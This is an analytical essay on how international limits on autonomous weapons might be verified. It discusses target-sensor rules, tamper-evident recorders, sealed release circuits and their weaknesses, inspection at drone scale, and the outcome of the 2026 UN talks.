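The best candidate for a physical correlate, a material feature that reliably goes with a capability, is the absence of any means of finding a target. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. If that is right, an autonomous weapon needs a sensor and a means of processing its data. A Mk-82 bomb without a guidance kit has neither, so no software could make it select a target.

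This is a functional difference in the sense SALT II used for tankers, and it depends much less on the owner's honesty than a fin or a painted stripe does. An inspector could check a plain bomb with a torch and a drawing, or with an X-ray image if the casing hid the inside, and would learn very little secret information.

Checking a weapon for target sensors is more useful than checking it for processors. Satellite-guided bombs need a computer to steer, but they cannot detect a target, so they can only go where someone has sent them. A rule against processors would needlessly prohibit these bombs, which a rule against target sensors would allow. A camera or radar is also harder to hide than a chip because it needs an opening or window to work through.

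The rule would have to apply to everything connected to the weapon. If it covered only the munition, Phalanx's bullets would pass even though the gun selects its own targets, and so would a satellite-guided bomb that received new coordinates in flight from a remote computer with a camera. An inspector would therefore have to confirm that the weapon cannot take instructions after release and examine whatever controls its release. For a plain bomb under a crewed aircraft, that means the aircraft's sensors and weapons computer, which an air force is much less willing to show than the bomb.

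The difference is also fairly easy to reverse. The kits that turn plain bombs into guided ones attach to the nose and tail, and are designed for crews to fit in the field. A stockpile of plain bombs is therefore weak evidence of what its owner could use a month later, unless the treaty also limits the kits. Kits are smaller and easier to hide than bombers, although the factories that make them might be easier to watch.

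The rule's scope is a bigger limitation than any of these. It separates weapons that plainly cannot choose a target from all others, which include most of the weapons that worry governments. A remotely piloted drone has a camera so its pilot can see, and often a processor in case the signal fails. An autonomous drone has the same two parts. A ban on drones with both parts would remove autonomous drones, but also drones that a person controls until impact, which neither Russia nor Ukraine seems likely to give up.

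## Proposals to make limits on autonomy physically checkable

No part of an existing weapon reliably marks it as autonomous, so a treaty that limits autonomy would have to add something for inspectors to check. Some researchers would add a recorder that keeps evidence of each human decision. Others would redesign the weapon so that inspectors need to examine only the part that fires. A third group would restrict whole classes of machine that anyone can recognise, instead of trying to detect autonomy.

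### Recording the human decision

The oldest detailed proposal is in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) by Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots. They thought a ban on all armed vehicles without crews would be easy to verify, because inspectors could see that most of them had no room for a crew. A treaty that banned autonomous firing but allowed remote control would be much harder to check. A remotely controlled weapon may already find, track and rank targets by itself, then wait for a person to say "go". Removing the wait "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". They considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no such option.

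They therefore proposed checking each attack after the event:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and video of the operator's hands on the controls. The operator and the commander each hold a physical key, and the weapon does not work without the keys.
2. The state keeps the part of this record that runs up to the commands to select and attack the target.
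3. A device on the console computes a hash of the record, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the original. It stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box" because its design would be public.
4. The console's box sends the string to a second box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit from time to time, check that the boxes work and copy the strings.

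The strings have no intelligence value, so the state reveals nothing about its tactics unless someone questions an attack. The organisation can then ask for the full record and recompute its hash. If the result matches the original string, the state has not altered the record since the attack. The times show whether the command came before the shot, and the console's string in the weapon's box shows that the console and weapon were in contact.

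This protects a record from later tampering but does not prevent a false record from being made at the time. A state could have a soldier press the button whenever the computer picked a target, and the boxes would store a valid command. Gubrud and Altmann accepted that it is difficult to prove that a command was a particular person's act. They also wanted rules on what information the commander must have, including enough to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's judgement. Video from the console might show how long an operator had to decide.

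Most armed drones in 2013 returned to base, where inspectors could have read the box, but a small attack drone destroys its box when it hits the target. The console's box would survive, but it would show only that someone sent a command, not that the drone had waited for one. The system would still be of some use in a case like the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia. If Russia had joined such a treaty and no registered console had recorded a command in the minutes before the strike, investigators would have strong grounds for suspicion, provided they could show that the drone was Russian.

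Gubrud and Altmann also expected militarily useful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. In a later paper, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they added routine inspections of the places where states develop, make and store nearly autonomous systems. They thought that the risk of being caught would outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". The benefits are less hypothetical now that jamming regularly cuts the link to drones in Ukraine. The argument about testing holds better for a swarm designed to sink warships than for a small drone, whose software a company could test on parked trucks in a field.

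### Opening only the part that fires

In *AI Verification*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Matthew Mittelsteadt (2021) proposed a way to inspect the weapon itself without reading all its software. He pointed out that most of a drone's many subsystems are irrelevant to checking limits on its autonomy. Inspectors had seemed to need access to all of them, since a program hidden in any unexamined part might control the weapon.

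One proposal divides a drone's systems into "quarantine zones", which stay closed, and "verification zones", which the owner opens. Inspectors assume that artificial intelligence (AI) may be running in any closed zone and trace where the weapon's instructions come from. They can certify the drone if orders to fire can come only from an open zone that receives them from a person, but not if an order can reach the weapon from a closed zone. The owner could therefore keep fuel management secret, but not the system that releases the weapons.

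The owner could separate the zones with an air gap, meaning no physical connection between them. It could also install a "checkpoint", a short program that passes on instructions only from approved sources. A checkpoint might let navigation software send coordinates to the weapon but block an order to fire. That would satisfy a treaty that required only human consent to fire, but not Gubrud and Altmann's rule that a person must also choose the target.

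Of these proposals, the air gap comes closest to a functionally related observable difference. Leaving out a wire removes an ability, as removing connectors did on the B-1B, and an inspector can check that the wire is missing. But Mittelsteadt conceded that few existing weapons can be divided so cleanly, and he expected the changes to come gradually as states designed new weapons.

For owners who refuse any software inspection, he suggested looking for specialised AI chips instead. He considered this only a "first pass", because an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone.

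Since an owner could change the code as soon as the inspectors left, Mittelsteadt also looked for ways to detect later changes. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one at the next visit, or a device on the weapon could broadcast the hash at intervals. A matching hash shows only that the code is the same as before, so it is reassuring only if someone read the code the first time. The inspectors would also need to read the memory with their own equipment, because if the drone's computer calculated the hash, an altered program could report the old one.

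Mittelsteadt also proposes monitoring the faint electromagnetic radiation that a drone's computer emits as it works. A sensor fixed to the drone would learn the normal pattern and signal any departure from it. In work funded by the Pentagon's research agency, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and jamming also change the pattern, and Mittelsteadt gives no false-alarm rate. If the sensor raised a false alarm once in a thousand checks, a fleet of 500 drones checked every hour would produce 12 a day.

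### Restricting what outsiders can already see

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth considered inspections a weak solution on their own, because a state can update software across a whole force much faster than it can build missiles. They thought monitoring the code continuously would help, but warned that if a state improved its software on the eve of a conflict, the resulting alarm might convince its rivals that it was breaking the treaty. They also suggested permanently storing the approved code in a chip, so that changing it would mean replacing a part.

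Their other approaches avoid the software. States could limit features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, weight, range or warhead. A government worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could seek a ban on all armed small drones, however they choose their targets. States could also regulate behaviour, for example how close an autonomous warship may come to other ships. A captain can check that distance by radar without knowing anything about the other ship's program, although the program could change the next day. States could also restrict the supply of specialised chips, if only a few countries made them and the weapon could not work without them. This would probably be hard, since investigators reported finding an Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone even though American export rules had restricted such sales to Russia since 2022.

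The case for limiting visible features rests partly on past arms control treaties. Scharre and Lamberth point out that several treaties, including SALT II, START and New START, limited whole classes of missile, whatever the missiles carried, but they do not discuss the bombers in those treaties. Neither Gubrud and Altmann nor Mittelsteadt discusses bomber conversions. This is an unfortunate omission, because the B-52H dispute is the best available evidence of what happens when inspectors have to judge a capability from electronics.

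More recent work on verifying AI agreements has focused on the data centres that train large general-purpose models. Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describe themselves as "cautious optimists" about this kind of verification, but they doubt that tools made by industry will protect secrets as well as states demand in arms control. No government is known to have built any of the proposed checks into a weapon for a treaty.

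### A release circuit, exhibited and sealed

Suppose a state owns 100 large uncrewed aircraft and wants to show that none of them can drop a bomb without a signal from an operator. Each bomb hangs from a rack that lets go when it receives an electric current. Engineers cut the wire from the aircraft's main computer to the rack and put a sealed box, the release lock, in the gap. The lock has its own radio receiver and a simple chip with a program that cannot be changed.

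To release a bomb, the operator's ground station sends a coded message containing the aircraft's number and a counter that rises with each message, so nobody can record a message and replay it. If the code is correct, the lock closes the circuit for ten seconds. The main computer can fly the aircraft, search for targets and request a release, but without the message, no current reaches the rack. In Mittelsteadt's terms, the lock, the rack and the wire between them form the verification zone, and the rest of the aircraft can stay closed to inspectors.

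The state exhibits the first modified aircraft, as New START required for converted bombers. The crew opens the panels along the release circuit and covers everything else. The inspectors trace the wires and hold a voltmeter to the rack. The crew first orders a release from the main computer while the ground station is off, and the meter should show no voltage. When the station is on and the operator presses the button, the meter should show a voltage. The inspectors then read the chip's program, record its hash, and put numbered seals on the lock and its connectors. On later visits they choose aircraft at random, check the seals and repeat the test.

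Testing the circuit with a voltmeter and tracing every wire that reaches the rack would give inspectors better evidence than Russia's inspectors had in 2015, since they could not test a circuit. Both checks are necessary because the aircraft's software could avoid using a hidden second wire during the voltmeter test.

At best, the inspectors could confirm that the aircraft in front of them could not drop a bomb from that rack, on that day, without a valid message. An owner could get round the check in several ways:

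| Way round the lock | What changes on the aircraft | Could inspectors find it? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program at the ground station sends the message | Nothing | Not by examining the aircraft | Recorders and personal keys at the station |
| The main computer holds a copy of the code and transmits the message to the lock itself | Software only | Only by reading the main computer | Create the code inside a sealed chip at the station, so that the owner never has a copy |
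| A mechanic runs a cable around the lock | One cable | Yes, from the cable or the broken seal | More frequent visits |
| A crew replaces the lock with a copy that always passes current | One spare part | Yes, from the seal or the voltmeter test | Count and seal the spare locks |
| The aircraft flies into the target | Nothing | No | None in the release circuit |

The easiest way to cheat is to change the software at the ground station. The lock cannot distinguish a message sent by a person from one sent by a program, so the aircraft would pass every inspection while a computer on the ground chose the targets and released the bombs. Inspecting the aircraft would therefore not be enough, and an inspector would need something like Gubrud and Altmann's recorders at the ground station.

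Keeping the owner from copying the code is also difficult, because the other side would want to watch the chip being made. The owner would then worry that the other side had learned how to block its weapons in a war. Mittelsteadt lists this kind of exposure to hackers among the drawbacks of making weapons easier to inspect.

Swapping the lock or running a cable around it would leave traces, but a mechanic could probably do either in an hour or two, whereas restoring a B-52H's wiring takes planned depot work. Even then, the bomber would need a nuclear missile, and those are few and closely guarded. An uncrewed aircraft without its lock needs only an ordinary bomb, which any air base has in quantity. The owner would also have most reason to remove the lock once an enemy began jamming the operator's signal, and by then inspections would presumably have stopped.

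### Whether secrecy rules out inspection

States commonly resist inspection because it reveals too much. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who describe a trade-off in which the openness one side needs to be sure that the other is complying "might also reveal vulnerabilities" that the first side could exploit in a war. Negotiators of nuclear treaties faced the same pressure and also had to protect commercial secrets, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

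This objection is weak when applied to the release lock alone. The lock contains nothing secret except its code, and its design could be public, like that of the glass boxes. An owner would have little credible reason to refuse to show a foreign officer a relay and a few metres of wire.

The objection gets stronger as inspectors try to close the gaps. Recordings from the ground station would show what the aircraft's sensors can detect and how operators choose targets. Reading the main computer would expose the targeting software. A commentator in War on the Rocks argues that the familiar problems of verification make each other worse in AI. Each added assurance may expose valuable information, while limiting the exposure leaves doubts that domestic opponents can use to demand more assurance. The release lock fits this pattern quite well, because the test that exposes the least information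 also provides the weakest proof, and fixing any of its weaknesses would require the owner to reveal more.

### Dozens of bombers and millions of drones

New START's inspectors had to watch 76 active B-52Hs at a few known bases. In March 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry said it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year. This is one country's plan from more than a year ago, but it gives a sense of the difference in scale.

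Random inspection can detect widespread alteration even in a very large drone fleet. If a state had altered 1 per cent of its drones, inspectors who tested about 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone, whether the state owned 100,000 or 4.5 million. But 1 per cent of 4.5 million is 45,000 drones. A state with a fleet that size could still do a great deal of damage by secretly altering only 1,000, and inspectors would need to test about 13,500 to have the same chance of catching it.

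Inspectors would also have to find the drones. Soldiers use up small drones within weeks, and many workshops make them, so there may never be a complete stock to sample from. Inspectors would be checking only the drones the owner had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* cites as a warning the early safeguards on civilian nuclear material, which were designed around declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Those weapons programmes all came to light or ended before they produced a bomb, but a nuclear programme takes years and needs large plants, which gives intelligence agencies time to find it. By contrast, if loading new software took two minutes a drone, ten technicians could alter 1,000 drones in an afternoon.

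Putting a lock on every drone would also be expensive. At $100 each, a low price for sealed military electronics, locks for 4.5 million drones would cost $450 million. The drones themselves often cost only a few hundred dollars each.

Supporters of verification can reply that it only has to reveal a militarily significant violation in time for a response, not catch every cheat. Mittelsteadt adds that uncertainty about being caught can deter cheating even when inspections would not reveal a violation in time. This reply is persuasive for large uncrewed aircraft, because a treaty covering a few hundred of them, with a sealed lock on each, could work roughly as New START did. But a state could alter a militarily significant number of small drones before the next inspection, so detection would probably come too late.

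### Rules that states keep without inspectors

Some arms control specialists think this concern with inspection is excessive, because states have followed many rules without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and on lasers designed to blind. The CNAS paper adds the 1925 ban on using poison gas, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union held back on weapons such as neutron bombs and anti-satellite weapons without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth found that an agreement's legal status made little difference to its success. Fear of retaliation in kind mattered more, as did a simple rule whose breach was obvious. "No gas" met that standard, while rules that allowed submarines or bombers to attack some targets but not others collapsed in wartime.

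On this view, governments should declare autonomous weapons unacceptable first and settle the technical details later. Gubrud and Altmann, who wanted both a norm and inspections, thought an early declaration would gain time. They would also have required soldiers and citizens to report violations. Such reporting could be a safeguard because the programmers who write targeting software know what it does, even if no inspector can read it. The treaties against landmines and cluster munitions rely heavily on a monitoring project run by campaigners, which Gubrud and Altmann call the treaties' de facto verification system.

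The precedents are less encouraging about detecting violations. A surgeon can recognise the wound from an expanding bullet, and doctors can recognise gas poisoning or eyes burned by a laser. Enemy soldiers could see the teeth on the German army's saw-backed bayonet of the First World War, which Scharre and Lamberth describe. Germany withdrew it after reports that captured soldiers who carried one were being tortured and killed. Nobody inspected these weapons, but each left physical evidence of its use. A drone that chooses its own target leaves the same wound as one steered by a pilot, so the victims cannot tell whether the other side broke the rule.

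Autonomy also has more military value than blinding lasers. Armies gave up little by forgoing blinding lasers, and they could still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. An army whose drones lose their signal near the target would give up much more by forgoing autonomy. Gas is a fairer comparison, since it had some military value and states still mostly obeyed the ban. But fear of retaliation deterred gas attacks partly because everyone could tell when an enemy had used gas.

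### What the UN talks decided

The 2026 talks on autonomous weapons settled almost none of this. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) reported that the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group listed elements for a possible agreement but did not decide whether the agreement would be binding. Before the review conference in November, Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked governments to give negotiators one year to write a binding protocol.

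The conference, which overran into the early morning of 21 November, did not agree to that. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites the *Guardian*, Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits, and the United States did not support binding rules. More than 100 states wanted a treaty, but the convention works by consensus, and the members agreed only to two more years of expert work.

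Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

Press reports of the conference mention no decision on verification. In September the expert group had already dropped the reference to traceability from its draft, the part closest to the records Gubrud and Altmann proposed. The convention also has no formal verification system that a new agreement could use.

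The Red Cross asked for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. These rules would be hard to check by inspection, because a drone trained to recognise people may have the same camera and processor as one trained to recognise trucks. Any member state could still propose recorders, sealed circuits or exhibitions during the next two years, but a single objection would block them.
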